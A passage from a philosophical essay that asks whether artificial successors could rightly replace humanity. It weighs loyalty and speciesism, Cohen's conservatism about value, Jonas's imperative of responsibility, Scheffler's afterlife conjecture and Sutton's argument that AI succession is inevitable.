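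The nation is a better model, because patriots care about generations who don't exist yet. A Basque separatist wants there to be Basques long after his death, without having any particular child in mind. His loyalty rests on a shared history, and on a language and institutions that people maintain together. Humanity has some of these in a weaker form. People everywhere use each other's mathematics and medicine, and they cooperated to eradicate smallpox. But nations also take in strangers, and an immigrant who learns the language and raises children in the country can become as good a citizen as anyone. If belonging depends on cooperation and common history, nonhuman successors who had worked beside humans for centuries would have a stronger claim to it than a human tribe that had never met anyone else.

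Humans also share the condition of being born helpless, getting hungry, falling in love, growing old and knowing that they will die. This may come closest to what people mean by "she's one of us", and most artificial successors would not share much of it. But loyalty based on this condition would depend on misfortunes that humans are trying to escape. If medicine cured ageing, people in the next century might share less of the condition with us than a mortal robot would, yet few defenders of humanity would feel less loyal to them.

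None of these relations includes all humans and only humans. That doesn't make the loyalty unreasonable, since most national loyalties have unclear boundaries too. But it does mean that a loyal human should expect hard cases, and that her loyalty will cover some successors.

### Jaquet's criticism

The philosopher François Jaquet would judge her less leniently. In *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* (2024), he counts discrimination as speciesist when species membership causes it, whatever reason the person gives. A direct defence of speciesism appeals to species itself, while an indirect defence appeals to something that tends to go with being human, such as intelligence. Jaquet rejects indirect defences on the principle that a feature can justify only discrimination based on that feature.

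A man might say that he prefers humans to artificial successors because humans can love. That reason would justify favouring loving beings over unloving ones. If someone convinces him that the successors love as deeply as we do and he still prefers humans, he was discriminating by species all along. Jaquet's principle is useful in this debate because we have already assumed that the successors have love, art and most of the other things people first cite as reasons to prefer humans.

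Favouring humans because they are worse off isn't a prejudice. Jaquet imagines Rick, a bald alien on a planet where all the bald aliens are miserable and all the hairy ones are happy. Rick favours the bald aliens because he believes that the interests of the miserable count for more. He isn't a racist, because he is responding to their misery rather than their baldness. In an emergency, a human with Rick's principles would help humans first if they were less happy than their successors. He would help the successors first if they became the less happy group, so he isn't loyal to humanity.

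Williams defended speciesism directly, so Jaquet's argument against indirect defences does not apply to him. The familiar argument against direct defences is Singer's, which relies on the principle that we should give equal consideration to equal interests. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet says Kagan showed that this principle has a problem on either reading. If it means that equal interests always have equal weight, it faces counterexamples, such as the common view that a murderer's comfort matters less than his victim's. If it means that they have equal weight unless there is a relevant difference, Singer has to assume that species is not a relevant difference, which is what he was trying to prove. Jaquet accepts the criticism but still thinks that speciesism is wrong. The fourth premise of the impartial argument, that species adds no value of its own, therefore needs better support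 than Singer gave it.

Some defenders of speciesism stop looking for a justification and appeal to common sense. They reason that humans so obviously matter more than cows that the case against speciesism must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it. Philosophers call such arguments Moorean, after G. E. Moore, who thought he was surer of having hands than of any sceptic's premises. *Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism* (Jaquet 2023) opposes this appeal to common sense, which is even weaker when used against successors, because nobody has any experience of living with them. One of Jaquet's own arguments is also weaker when applied to successors. *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* traces the belief that humans matter much more than animals to meat-eaters' need to feel less uneasy about harming animals. Since people don't eat artificial minds, that explanation can't account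 for most of the wish that humans should outlast them.

### Panickssery's preference for her own kind

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery states the partial view without a theory of value in *Why I Am Not a Successionist* (2025). She agrees that a definition of value on which only biological humans count would be hard to justify. She opposes replacement because of "a preference toward my own kind", which she says biology has built into her. She prefers her family to strangers with similar traits, and she would not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. If extinction were nearly inevitable, she would want a worthy AI successor, but she rejects the idea that we should choose to be replaced because the successor would be better.

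She would accept very gradual change in humans in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She might even accept descendants who had evolved inside a fast, perfectly accurate simulation of her family, provided that every ancestor along the way really lived. She sets this condition because she values her children for themselves and not for the grandchildren they might produce.

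Both of her main examples include a wrong that anyone could object to. Killing or sterilising relatives violates their rights, and so does sterilising chimps, if chimps have rights. To test the preference alone, suppose her brothers and sisters all freely decide to adopt. She might be sorry that the family line was ending, but she would probably love her adopted nieces and nephews, and she would hardly think something terrible had happened. People may care more about their species than about their family line, so the example doesn't refute her. But it suggests much of the family comparison's force comes from the killing and sterilisation.

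One commenter objected that he also has a built-in desire to hurt people who vigorously oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. Someone replied by distinguishing drives that sabotage our other aims from preferences that don't. The commenter answered that a preference for humans does conflict with other aims, because a world with no room for sentient AIs might have less joy and variety. The commenter's argument is the stronger one. A preference's biological origin is relevant to how much we should trust it but doesn't settle whether to keep it, and the disagreement is about whether this preference conflicts with our other aims. The commenter also said that humans can love beings who aren't their kin, and might one day create some who inspire more love than humans do.

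Another commenter thought that people want such different futures that perhaps no outcome would please more than half of them. Panickssery replied that most people surely prefer that AI not replace humanity in the foreseeable future. That seems likely, and it matters for who gets to decide. But a majority's preference does not show what would be best, and she doesn't say that it does. She wrote in the comments that she values her family more than other people's, but that it would be weird to tell others to value her family more than their own.

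### What partiality cannot show

Panickssery's remark about families shows the limit of the whole position, because agent-relative reasons like hers give outsiders no reason to agree. An Arsenal supporter has a reason to want Arsenal to win and can rationally be delighted when they do, but it would be strange for her to claim that the league is better whenever Arsenal win it. Similarly, humans can answer the attitude question by appealing to loyalty, but this doesn't show that a future of successors would be any worse.

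Successors could be loyal to their own kind too. In the earlier example, one human with a welfare of 60 uses the same resources as two successors with a welfare of 80 each. A loyal human who triples the weight of human welfare compares 180 with 160 and chooses the human. A loyal successor who triples the weight of successor welfare compares 60 with 480 and chooses the successors. The two can agree about every fact, including what an impartial observer would say, and still want different things without either being mistaken.

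Williams would have disliked this way of putting it, because he thought there was no impartial observer for the loyal human to disagree with. But if there is no such observer, nobody can say that the world would simply be worse without humans, any more than that it would simply be better with successors in it. He wrote that human activities can have or lack significance only from our point of view, unless we one day meet other creatures whose point of view we could respect. Conscious, thoughtful successors would be such creatures, and after the last human died, theirs might be the only point of view left.

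Machine successors could use Williams's argument too. One could send help to a burning data centre because another successor there is "one of us", and could ask any wavering machine which side it was on. A human who has defended her own loyalty as a reason that needs no further support can hardly demand that the successors justify theirs. She can still oppose them, bargain with them or, as Williams suggested for the aliens in his example, agree to live at a distance.

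The situation is less even before any successors exist, because only humans then have loyalties to act on. Leaving successors unbuilt kills no one, so a fairly modest partiality could be enough to justify it. Someone who accepts Shiller's duty to benefit future generations would reply that the humans are favouring themselves and denying enormous benefits to everyone who might have lived, and would ask why a preference that gives no reason to anybody else should decide the whole future.

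## Whether humanity has a value that better successors cannot replace

Humans who are loyal to their species have a reason to want it to last that a visiting alien would not share. To show that the world itself would lose something if humans died out, a defender of human survival has to find a value in humanity that anyone could recognise. Happiness, knowledge and virtue are not enough, because successors could have more of each. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen described a different kind of value, which a thing has because it is the particular thing it is.

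### Valuing a thing and valuing what is good in it

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could take its place. Cohen was a Marxist, and he was not defending right-wing politics. He argues against the view that objects matter only for the value they hold, which implies that we should exchange one object for another whenever the second holds more value.

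Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the disagreement with Michelangelo's David. Suppose Michelangelo had carved David from a unique material, then realised he could destroy the statue and use the material for an even more beautiful one of Eve. Someone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the world should tell him to go ahead. On Cohen's view, that person treats David as a container for beauty and fails to value the statue itself.

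Despite this bias, Cohen accepts that destroying the original may be right if the replacement is good enough, though we should still lament what we lost. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, compares this kind of valuing with love. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job would have good reason to regret the exchange even if the new children were cleverer and kinder.

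Cohen distinguishes personal value from particular value, two ways of valuing something for more than the value in it. Personal value depends on a person's relation to the thing. A bride may keep her wedding dress, although she could afford a finer one, because she was married in it. Particular value doesn't require such a relation, so a person who has never been to Florence still has a reason to want Michelangelo's David to survive.

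An argument from humanity's personal value is again an appeal to loyalty. But if humanity has particular value, a future without humans lacks something even from an alien's point of view.

### What the particular thing would be

Cohen wrote about a related subject, improving humans rather than replacing them. In a passage quoted by Pugh and colleagues, he describes a man who gradually replaces the defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and calls this "surely a ghastly scenario". He also said that he would not want to remove all of humanity's bad features, such as envy, partly because they are part of what makes us the particular creatures we cherish. If he was right, successors without envy might be better than us but still a poor substitute.

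Mogensen notes that some philosophers treat humanity itself as something to conserve. They need to say what exactly that is. It can't be the people now alive, since nearly all of them will be dead in a century whether or not successors take over. Institutions are a better model. Nebel includes the University of Oxford among the things we have reason to preserve, and it has outlived many generations of members. But Oxford admitted only men for centuries and remained the same university after women joined. It would presumably still be Oxford if it one day admitted machines. Someone who values humanity as a long-lasting community therefore has to explain why artificial members would end it. She could reply that humanity is a family line, but then she is valuing descent, which not everyone will think worth conserving.

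A second version of the Michelangelo story raises another difficulty. This time he has enough material to carve Eve without touching David, but as soon as he finishes her, he thinks of a better statue he could make by destroying her. Pugh and colleagues find destroying Eve much easier to accept than destroying David. They conclude that the reason to preserve David comes mainly from its long history and its place in human art, which they count as personal value, and that a statue's mere existence gives a much weaker reason to preserve it.

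If value depends on history, humanity has an advantage over its first successors at the moment of a handover, because it has some 300,000 years of history and they would have none. But Pugh and colleagues may be too quick to call this value personal, because an alien archaeologist with no ties to us could learn our history and wish we had survived.

The philosopher Toby Handfield is more sceptical. He argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may also favour prolonging it, but he expects them eventually to favour hastening its end. Resisting this conclusion would require humanity's particular value to outweigh any impartial reasons for hastening that end.

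### Frick on sustaining humanity

Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) compares two explanations of why we should keep humanity going. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives, which successors could do better than we can. The other is that humanity has final value, as natural wonders and great works of art do, and that sustaining it is the appropriate response to that value. Someone who values the Sistine Chapel ceiling has a reason to pay for its restoration but no reason to want a second one. Likewise, valuing humanity gives us a reason to keep it in existence but no reason to increase the number of humans.

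This view suits people who share Narveson's view about creating happy lives but still think the end of humanity would be a loss. Many of them hold the intuition of neutrality, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse.

Frick also discusses John Broome's "greediness objection" to this intuition. Suppose a policy slightly harms a thousand living people and also causes a thousand happy people to be born. If the births are neutral, the harm should make the outcome worse. But if "neutral" means that we cannot rank a world with the extra people against a world without them, we may be unable to call the outcome worse. The births of twenty billion successors might likewise prevent us from saying that the loss of humanity makes the outcome worse, so a defender of humanity's final value who also accepts neutrality needs an answer to Broome.

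It is also unclear what exactly has this value. According to Finneron-Burns, Frick asks what would count as humanity surviving but gives no positive answer. If humanity is valuable because its members reason, love and make art, successors who do the same would have final value too. If it is valuable simply as a biological species, so is each of the hundreds of thousands of beetle species, and few people would give up much to save one.

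A third possibility is that reason and art make humanity valuable without making it replaceable by others who have them. The features that make something valuable need not be all that we value about it. Nebel quotes Yeats's poem about loving a woman for herself alone and not for her yellow hair. A man may have fallen in love with his wife for her wit and still be unwilling to exchange her for someone wittier. Shiller's reply that artificial beings could be more diverse does not affect this possibility.

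This seems the best way to defend humanity's final value, but it also limits how much we would lose if successors replaced us. If the Mona Lisa burned and an indistinguishable copy survived, the loss would be real but much smaller than if nothing like the painting survived. Likewise, a world in which successors write novels and fall in love keeps much of what made humanity worth preserving.

### Jonas and the capacity for responsibility

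The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave a different reason to preserve humanity in his 1979 book *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He thought that modern technology had given people the power to end human life. Ethics therefore needed a new commandment, that we act so that the effects of our actions are compatible with the permanence of "genuine human life". Because the life must be "genuine", it would not be enough for a population to survive only in a drugged stupor.

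Jonas based the commandment on the view that humans are free, and so are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for what they do. He called us "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". A lion cannot wrong the gazelle it kills. If we disappeared and left no one like us, things might still go well or badly for lions and gazelles, but no one would have a duty to do anything about it. Jonas's model of responsibility was a parent with a newborn baby, whose helplessness gives anyone able to help a duty to do so. He thought our first responsibility was to ensure that responsible beings continue to exist.

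If the commandment rests on the capacity for responsibility, a responsible successor would satisfy it. Successors could keep promises, look after animals and answer for their mistakes. A defender of *Homo sapiens* can point out that Jonas wrote "human", but humans were the only responsible beings he knew of, and the capacity for responsibility is not by definition tied to our biology.

Jonas's earlier philosophy of biology suggests an objection. He held that an organism has to keep itself alive through metabolism, so its existence is at stake for it in a way that a machine's is not. Perhaps only beings who can perish understand what it is to care for something fragile. But an artificial mind would also need energy and repairs, and it could be destroyed. And if medicine made a woman immortal, she could still take responsibility for a child.

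Jonas does disagree with the welfare theories about which successors are acceptable. Suppose all twenty billion successors in S were contented, childlike machines that could not tell right from wrong. On the total view, S would be just as good as before. For Jonas, almost everything that mattered would be gone, and a smaller, unhappier population of responsible machines would be far better.

Jonas also thought that when humanity's existence is at stake, we should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. We might wrongly conclude that the successors understood responsibility when they had only learned to talk about it, and nobody could correct the mistake after the last human died. This is a good reason for humans to survive until we are sure about the successors, but it gets weaker as the evidence about them improves.

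### The reversal test

The main objection to all these arguments is that people tend to prefer whatever they already have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational, and they review the evidence for it. In one study, two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with unreliable service, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the first group, 60.2% chose to keep their service, and only 5.7% chose the second group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep theirs, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service at the higher price. People who think the future should belong to humans may have the same bias.

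To detect the bias, Bostrom and Ord propose asking people who think a change in one direction would be bad what they think of a change in the opposite direction. The LessWrong page *Reversal test* gives the example of lifespan. A person who opposes longer lives should either welcome shorter ones or have strong reasons to believe that the present length is best, because it would be a surprising coincidence if, of all the possible lengths, ours were already ideal.

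The test needs adapting because replacement is not a matter of degree. Suppose successors have always lived on Earth and humans have never existed. Some engineers work out how to make humans and propose that the successors stop making more of their own kind and leave the planet to us. If humans fared worse and used more resources, as in the earlier example, hardly anyone would support the proposal. But this proves little, because someone who thinks humans have a special value could still reject such a large loss of welfare.

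A better version makes humans and successors equally happy and has them need the same resources. Someone who cares only about welfare will be indifferent between them. Someone who thinks the world is better for containing *Homo sapiens* should want humans to replace existing successors. Someone who agrees with Cohen will want to keep whoever is already there, whether humans or successors.

Most people would probably leave the successors alone, although that is only a guess. If so, their preference for humans in our own world must come from loyalty, status quo bias, or something like Cohen's principle, rather than from a belief that humans are the best beings to have.

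Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test considers a forced change that people later have the chance to undo. Imagine that a plague makes everyone infertile, and the last humans build successors so that somebody will live after them. Two hundred years later, the successors discover a cure and a store of frozen human embryos. Few people would say that the successors should die out to give the Earth back. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, if we would not undo the replacement after it happened, we should doubt our reasons for opposing it before it happened.

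But many people would want the successors to raise at least some of the embryos. Status quo bias can't explain that wish, because by then the status quo contains no humans. Cohen's principle doesn't explain it easily either, unless bringing back an extinct species counts as conserving it, as rebuilding a burned cathedral might. The wish fits better with the idea that humanity's existence adds some value of its own.

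### Nebel's reply

Nebel accepts that conservatives have a bias towards the status quo but denies that the bias is always irrational. As he states it, Cohen's principle is that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist now, even if we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. If that is true, someone can consistently favour humans in our world and successors in a world where they already exist, since in each case she wants to keep something valuable that exists. Similarly, a happily married man can admit that he might have married another woman, and that he would then have been just as unwilling to exchange her for his actual wife. The principle gives a good explanation for such preferences, which is enough for them to pass the reversal test.

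Cohen had hoped to avoid the test because Bostrom and Ord restrict it to judgments about consequences, and he thought his view concerned how we should treat valuable things. Nebel replies that the principle affects consequences too, because an outcome may be better in one respect if we did what we had reason to do in bringing it about, which includes preserving what was valuable.

He calls his defence a partial rescue, because other reasons can outweigh the reason to preserve. He also says he has not given a new argument for the principle, so a critic who rejects it can still call the preference for humans a bias.

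The principle also covers only valuable things. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic from the left side of the road to the right at no cost to anyone. Many people would see no reason to refuse, because there is nothing valuable about driving on the left. The reversal test cannot settle whether humanity is more like a great painting or a traffic rule. Most people will find the painting a better comparison, but that is because they already think humanity is valuable for its own sake.

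### How much better successors would have to be

Cohen did not say how strong the bias should be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes an early version of the paper in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book, at least expresses the question as an inequality. If x is the value in the existing thing, y the value in its replacement and Δ(x) the existing thing's particular value, we should replace it only if y − x > Δ(x).

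In the earlier example, total welfare was 600 billion units in H, the human future, and 1,600 billion in S, the successors' future. If those are the only options, humans should stay only if humanity's particular value is at least 1,000 billion units. If that value were fixed, the gap would eventually exceed it, because each generation adds another 1,000 billion. The conservative should therefore say that the value accumulates for as long as humanity lasts. That is plausible, since a cathedral that stands for a thousand years seems to add more to the world than one that burns down after ten.

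Bader objects that the successors will have particular value of their own as soon as they exist. Suppose this value is 1,200 billion units for humanity and the same for the successors. Before the replacement, only humanity's particular value counts, so we would be giving up 1,800 billion units for 1,600 billion and should refuse. Afterwards, the successors' particular value counts too, so the same exchange has given up 1,800 billion units for 2,800 billion. The theory therefore implies that people should dread the replacement beforehand and be glad of it afterwards.

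Such a change of attitude isn't always irrational. A couple may have good reasons not to want another child and still be delighted later with one who arrives by accident. But if we know that we will have reason to be glad, it is hard to explain why that reason should count for nothing now.

Bader's next problem is about choosing between replacements. Suppose humanity contains 600 billion units of value, plus a particular value of 500 billion. Successors built to a first design would contain 1,000 billion. That gain of 400 billion is less than humanity's particular value, so it would not justify replacing us. Successors built to an improved design would contain 1,200 billion, and that gain of 600 billion would be enough. But if engineers build the first design anyway, those successors acquire a particular value too, say another 500 billion. Replacing them with the improved design would then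 gain only 200 billion, so they should stay, and nobody has any reason to correct the mistake of building them.

That result is awkward for the theory, but it is not absurd when applied to conscious beings. It gives humans a reason to wait for very good successors, because the first ones to exist will have a claim to remain. It also protects those successors from being replaced by a slightly better machine, which Hendrycks's impartial AI would not do.

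Bader suggests dropping the extra value and saying that existing things have a status we must respect. Humans could then refuse to be exchanged for S without claiming that their existence is worth 1,000 billion units. But a rule about how to treat humanity would settle only the action question and leave the value question open. It might also give no grounds for objecting to a last generation that freely has no children, because those people would not be destroying anything. Cohen's principle is more demanding, since it sometimes requires people to preserve a valuable thing, not just to avoid damaging it.

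In a later paper, *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) favours object-affecting conservatism, whose name recalls the person-affecting views of population ethics. Applied to humanity, the view implies that ending humanity would be bad for humanity, while declining to create successors would not be bad for any successor, since none would exist. This explains why we may refuse to replace humanity with better successors, and why nobody should reverse the replacement once it has happened. But it assumes that things can go well or badly for humanity itself, not only for the people who belong to it, which many philosophers would deny.

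### How many humans the view requires

If humanity's final value gives no reason to increase the number of humans, it also gives no reason to keep billions of them. In the earlier example, each human leaves total welfare 100 units lower than it would be if successors had the same resources. A community of ten million humans would therefore lower total welfare by 1 billion units, out of the 1,600 billion in S. Someone who valued human survival at only a thousandth of the successors' total welfare should still want that community to exist. But she would have no reason to prefer ten billion humans to ten million, because the species survives either way.

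How large the community must be depends on what is valuable about humanity. A few thousand people on an island might be enough to keep *Homo sapiens* from dying out. If the value lies in human civilisation, the community must also be able to run universities, train surgeons and fill an orchestra, which might take millions of people but seems unlikely to take eight billion.

Cohen's principle protects the eight billion people now alive, since each of them is a particular valuable being. Nebel's list of things worth preserving includes "Jane Doe from Boise" alongside the Mona Lisa. But the principle doesn't protect children who are never conceived. If people freely had smaller families until only ten million humans remained, and the successors settled everywhere else, neither Cohen's principle nor Frick's would give much reason to object.

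If a small human community survived but most science, politics and art belonged to successors, many people who dislike the idea of replacement would dislike that future almost as much. They worry less about the extinction of a species than about human projects ending or passing to strangers.

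## Whether artificial successors could be our heirs

Most people die with things unfinished and count on others to carry them on. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argued that far more of our lives depends on this expectation than we notice. Scheffler, a philosopher who doesn't believe in life after death, used "the afterlife" to mean only that other people will go on living after we die. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether those who carry on after us have to be human.

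### Doomsday and infertility

Scheffler asks his audience to suppose that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their deaths. He thinks most people would feel dismay, and many would lose interest in what they had been doing. He also thinks hardly anyone would say that it didn't matter because they wouldn't be there, and that few would weigh all the joy the asteroid would end against all the cruelty before deciding whether to be upset.

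Some of that dismay is for friends and children who would die young, so Scheffler turns to a case without early deaths. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live out a normal life, and humanity will end when the youngest die of old age. James imagined people sinking into apathy, and a government that opens pornography shops because even sex has lost its appeal. Scheffler doesn't insist on these details, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He makes exceptions for relief from severe pain, probably for friendship, and for games, because goals such as putting a hotel on a Monopoly square were already pointless.

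Everyone now alive will die before very long, and no government treats this as an emergency. The infertile world differs only in that nobody new is born. Scheffler concludes from the conjecture that, in some respects, the existence of strangers not yet conceived matters more to us than our own survival. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* objects that a thing can be necessary for everything we care about without mattering more than what we care about. Otherwise, the Big Bang would matter more to us than our families. The objection seems right, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that much of what we do depends on somebody coming after us.

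Susan Wolf raised a more serious difficulty in a commentary published with the lectures. According to the review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her example is Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy would have had a point if the end were about eighty years away. Wolf thinks he should do his homework even then. She accepts that the news would be disorienting, but thinks people would have no good reason to stay demoralised. In time they should "snap out of it" and go on creating beauty, gaining wisdom and helping each other.

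The conjecture is about how people would react, while Wolf is asking how they should. But Scheffler also suspects that the reaction would often be justified. Suppose a drug could give a scientist the false belief that humanity will continue. She wouldn't expect taking it to make her research worthwhile again, so she must think that the value of her research depends on the future itself and not on her confidence. This argument is persuasive for work whose benefits all lie far ahead, but much less so for a string quartet playing to a full hall, and Scheffler himself is unsure about purely intellectual work. The more of our activities Wolf can show would still be worthwhile without a future, the less we need heirs of any kind.

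### Three projects and who could take them over

In a footnote, Scheffler imagines a new species of nonhuman persons appearing on Earth just as humans disappear, and asks whether that would restore our confidence in what we do. If we mainly want our values and traditions to last, then "nonhuman persons with our values might do just as well", and humans without our values would be no help. He thinks the new species might console us somewhat, depending on its nature and how its history related to ours, but that it wouldn't seem as good as human survival. We want to feel at home in the future, as if it were a party we had to leave early and not a gathering of strangers, and he doubts that another species could give us that feeling.

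He may be right about a species that appears overnight, but successors who had lived beside humans for two centuries would not really be strangers. Future humans could also be strangers to us. Boston Review describes a future in which Mafia-like families fight each other across the galaxy, or everybody does nothing but take part in reality shows. Either future would be human, but it would do little to make our present efforts seem worthwhile.

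Suppose a researcher hopes that her work will lead to a cure for cancer in a hundred years. Scheffler chose cancer research as an example because success may be a long way off and because its value lies in helping large numbers of people over a long time. Artificial successors might well finish the science. But they have no cells to turn cancerous, and if humans had died out, only other animals would be left to cure. Human cancer would have disappeared only because there were no humans left to get it. The successors could therefore complete her research without achieving what she wanted. If humans dwindled slowly, however, a cure that the successors found early on could still spare millions of people.

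A musical tradition is easier to pass on. Scheffler describes traditions as practices people devise to preserve what they value beyond a single lifetime, and participants can see themselves as custodians. Suppose an old fiddler knows three hundred tunes from her valley, and her only pupils are artificial. If they learn the tunes, argue about tempo, write new ones and teach others, they have done all she could have hoped for from human pupils. But the tradition has died if they only store recordings, however perfect the sound. Songs about hunger or childbirth are harder to pass on because the singers would be singing about things that cannot happen to them, though human singers often do that too.

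Harry Frankfurt, another commentator, thought that writing a string quartet could satisfy the composer even if nobody would be around to hear it for long. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, replies that someone can believe music is valuable without feeling motivated to produce more of it, and that an achievement is incomplete without an audience. He also thinks that we want to leave traces that express who we are, and that we partly survive in the experiences these traces give others. If we saved rhinos from extinction, they would outlive us but not remember us, and Altshuler considers this a weak substitute. Conscious successors who listened to the quartet and argued about it would provide nearly everything he asks for, and he allows that the afterlife may not have to be human.

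Artificial heirs would need some independence. *The Significance of Future Generations* (Altshuler, 2020) presents Simone de Beauvoir as a forerunner of Scheffler. She held that whatever we achieve is only a starting point, which other free people can build on or ignore. By that standard, a machine whose designers had compelled it to love fiddle music would be a poor heir, because it was never free to reject the music.

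A family line is the hardest of the three to pass on. No machine can give a couple descendants of their own blood. If they want someone to keep the family's name, recipes and stories, an artificial child who grew up in their house could do this as well as an adopted one. Most artificial successors wouldn't grow up in a family, though. A mind trained on everybody's writing would be no more this couple's heir than their neighbours'. It might be an heir to humanity in general, but that would be little comfort to parents who had hoped for grandchildren.

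Whether successors can take over a project therefore depends on whether its aim includes humans. The cancer researcher wants to help human patients and the couple want grandchildren, but the fiddler wants somebody to play the tunes, which successors could do. According to the reading notes *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), Seana Shiffrin thinks we dread doomsday less because it would ruin particular projects than because it would end the human practice of valuing things. If she is right, successors who cared deeply about things of their own would preserve much of what we fear losing, even if they let all the fiddler's tunes be forgotten.

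### Mind children

Other writers say that artificial successors would be our descendants, not just beings who took over our work. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw a world where humanity has given way to its "artificial progeny". He believed that a person is a pattern and a process, and that anyone whose pattern continued in a machine would survive. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, quotes him as saying "The rest is jelly". If he was right, the couple without grandchildren could continue their line as software, and biological humanity could end without anybody dying.

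The New Atlantis article replies that a machine with perfect memory, new senses and much faster thoughts would have very little in common with the person it came from. The closest comparison would be an adult and the baby in an old photograph. The article adds that we can't judge the machines' world to be better than ours, because our distant lemur-like ancestors could not have imagined a good human life. But this example supports Moravec more than his critic. Those ancestors would be terrified in a city, yet few people conclude that human lives are worthless or that their descendants should have stayed in the trees.

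Robin Hanson, who rejected the comparison of AIs with alien invaders, says in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that evolved creatures indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He also expects our human descendants to become much stranger than people who fear AI assume. Someone who would accept the humans of the year 3000 even if their customs were repellent therefore needs a reason to reject equally strange AIs.

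This comparison shows that human descent guarantees very little about the future, but not how much strangeness we should accept from anyone. Consistency requires us to hold human descendants and AIs to the same standard, which can be strict. If we learned that our great-grandchildren were going to enjoy torture, we would try to prevent it, and we could respond in the same way to AIs with the same tastes.

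In 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan published Hanson's ratings of several futures, from 0 to 10, on Econlib. Hanson gave a 2 to a future in which humans carry on without AI until they naturally go extinct. He gave a 5 to one that reaches the age of "ems", software emulations of human brains, and a 4.9 if biological humans go extinct a year later. Caplan wrote that even an infinite population of ems would not mitigate the disaster of human extinction. Hanson replied that a fall from 5 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. That is true, but on his scale, reaching the age of ems is still worth thirty times as much as keeping biological humans after that. Ems are an unusually favourable case for seeing artificial minds as our descendants, because each one begins as a copy of a particular person.

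### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, made a different argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
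3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable, but his argument does not show that this is inevitable. Countries without a common government have agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so restraint is possible without a unified point of view. The most intelligent people seldom govern, although a gap as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees might give the more intelligent side power. Even if all four steps of his argument are correct, augmented humans could hold power, or AIs could hold it while ordinary humans live on.

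These steps don't imply that succession would be good. Death is inevitable too, and people still try to postpone it and to die well. Sutton doesn't claim that succession must be good, and he told Patel that the outcomes could be good, less good or bad.

Sutton has separate reasons for encouraging people to think positively. He thinks understanding intelligence would be a triumph for science, and he finds the present state of the world "pretty bad". He also describes four stages of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. He calls this taking the point of view of the universe, but unlike Sidgwick's version, it leaves out welfare, since the fourth stage would be just as dramatic if the designed beings felt nothing. Patel responded to the complaint about the present by pointing out that Russians unhappy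 with the tsar in the 1900s still had reason to ask what kind of change they would get.

Hanson claims that AIs are literally our descendants, but Sutton thinks we can choose whether to regard them as our offspring and be proud, or as something alien and be horrified. If kinship is a matter of choice, it can't by itself give a reluctant person a reason to welcome AIs. Patel pointed out that even kinship would not be enough reason to hand over the future, since Nazis were human and we wouldn't want to hand it to them.

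Near the end of the interview, Sutton said that change should be voluntary, not imposed. But if succession will happen whatever people want, some of them will not have chosen it. He could reply that only the broad direction is inevitable, and that people can still choose how and when it happens. In that case, those who want humans to keep a place in the future can argue for that as one of the choices.

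### How far successors resemble children

Patel compared making AI to raising children. He said parents shouldn't decide that their son will become president, but they can teach him to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but thought parents can still give their children a good education.

The comparison with parenthood is more useful as advice to designers than as an argument for replacement. Parents normally live alongside their children for decades, so they can see how the children turn out, apologise for mistakes and be looked after in old age. They eventually die, but usually not because they had children. If humanity disappeared soon after making its successors, it would resemble a parent who dies in childbirth more than a typical parent.

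Children are also born into an existing community. A boy whose parents teach him to be cruel may still learn kindness from a grandmother, a teacher or a neighbor, and he is small and weak while he learns. Each couple raises only a few children, so no single couple's errors can spoil a whole generation. But one company might make millions of artificial minds from the same design, and they might be stronger than their makers before anyone noticed a flaw.

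Artificial beings could still come to be like our children if they arrived gradually, grew up among humans and learned from many different people. But that would require humans to stay around for a long time, and once the two groups were living together as a family, it is hard to see why the humans would have to disappear. The comparison with children therefore supports having successors more than it supports being replaced by them.

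### Successors as insurance against extinction

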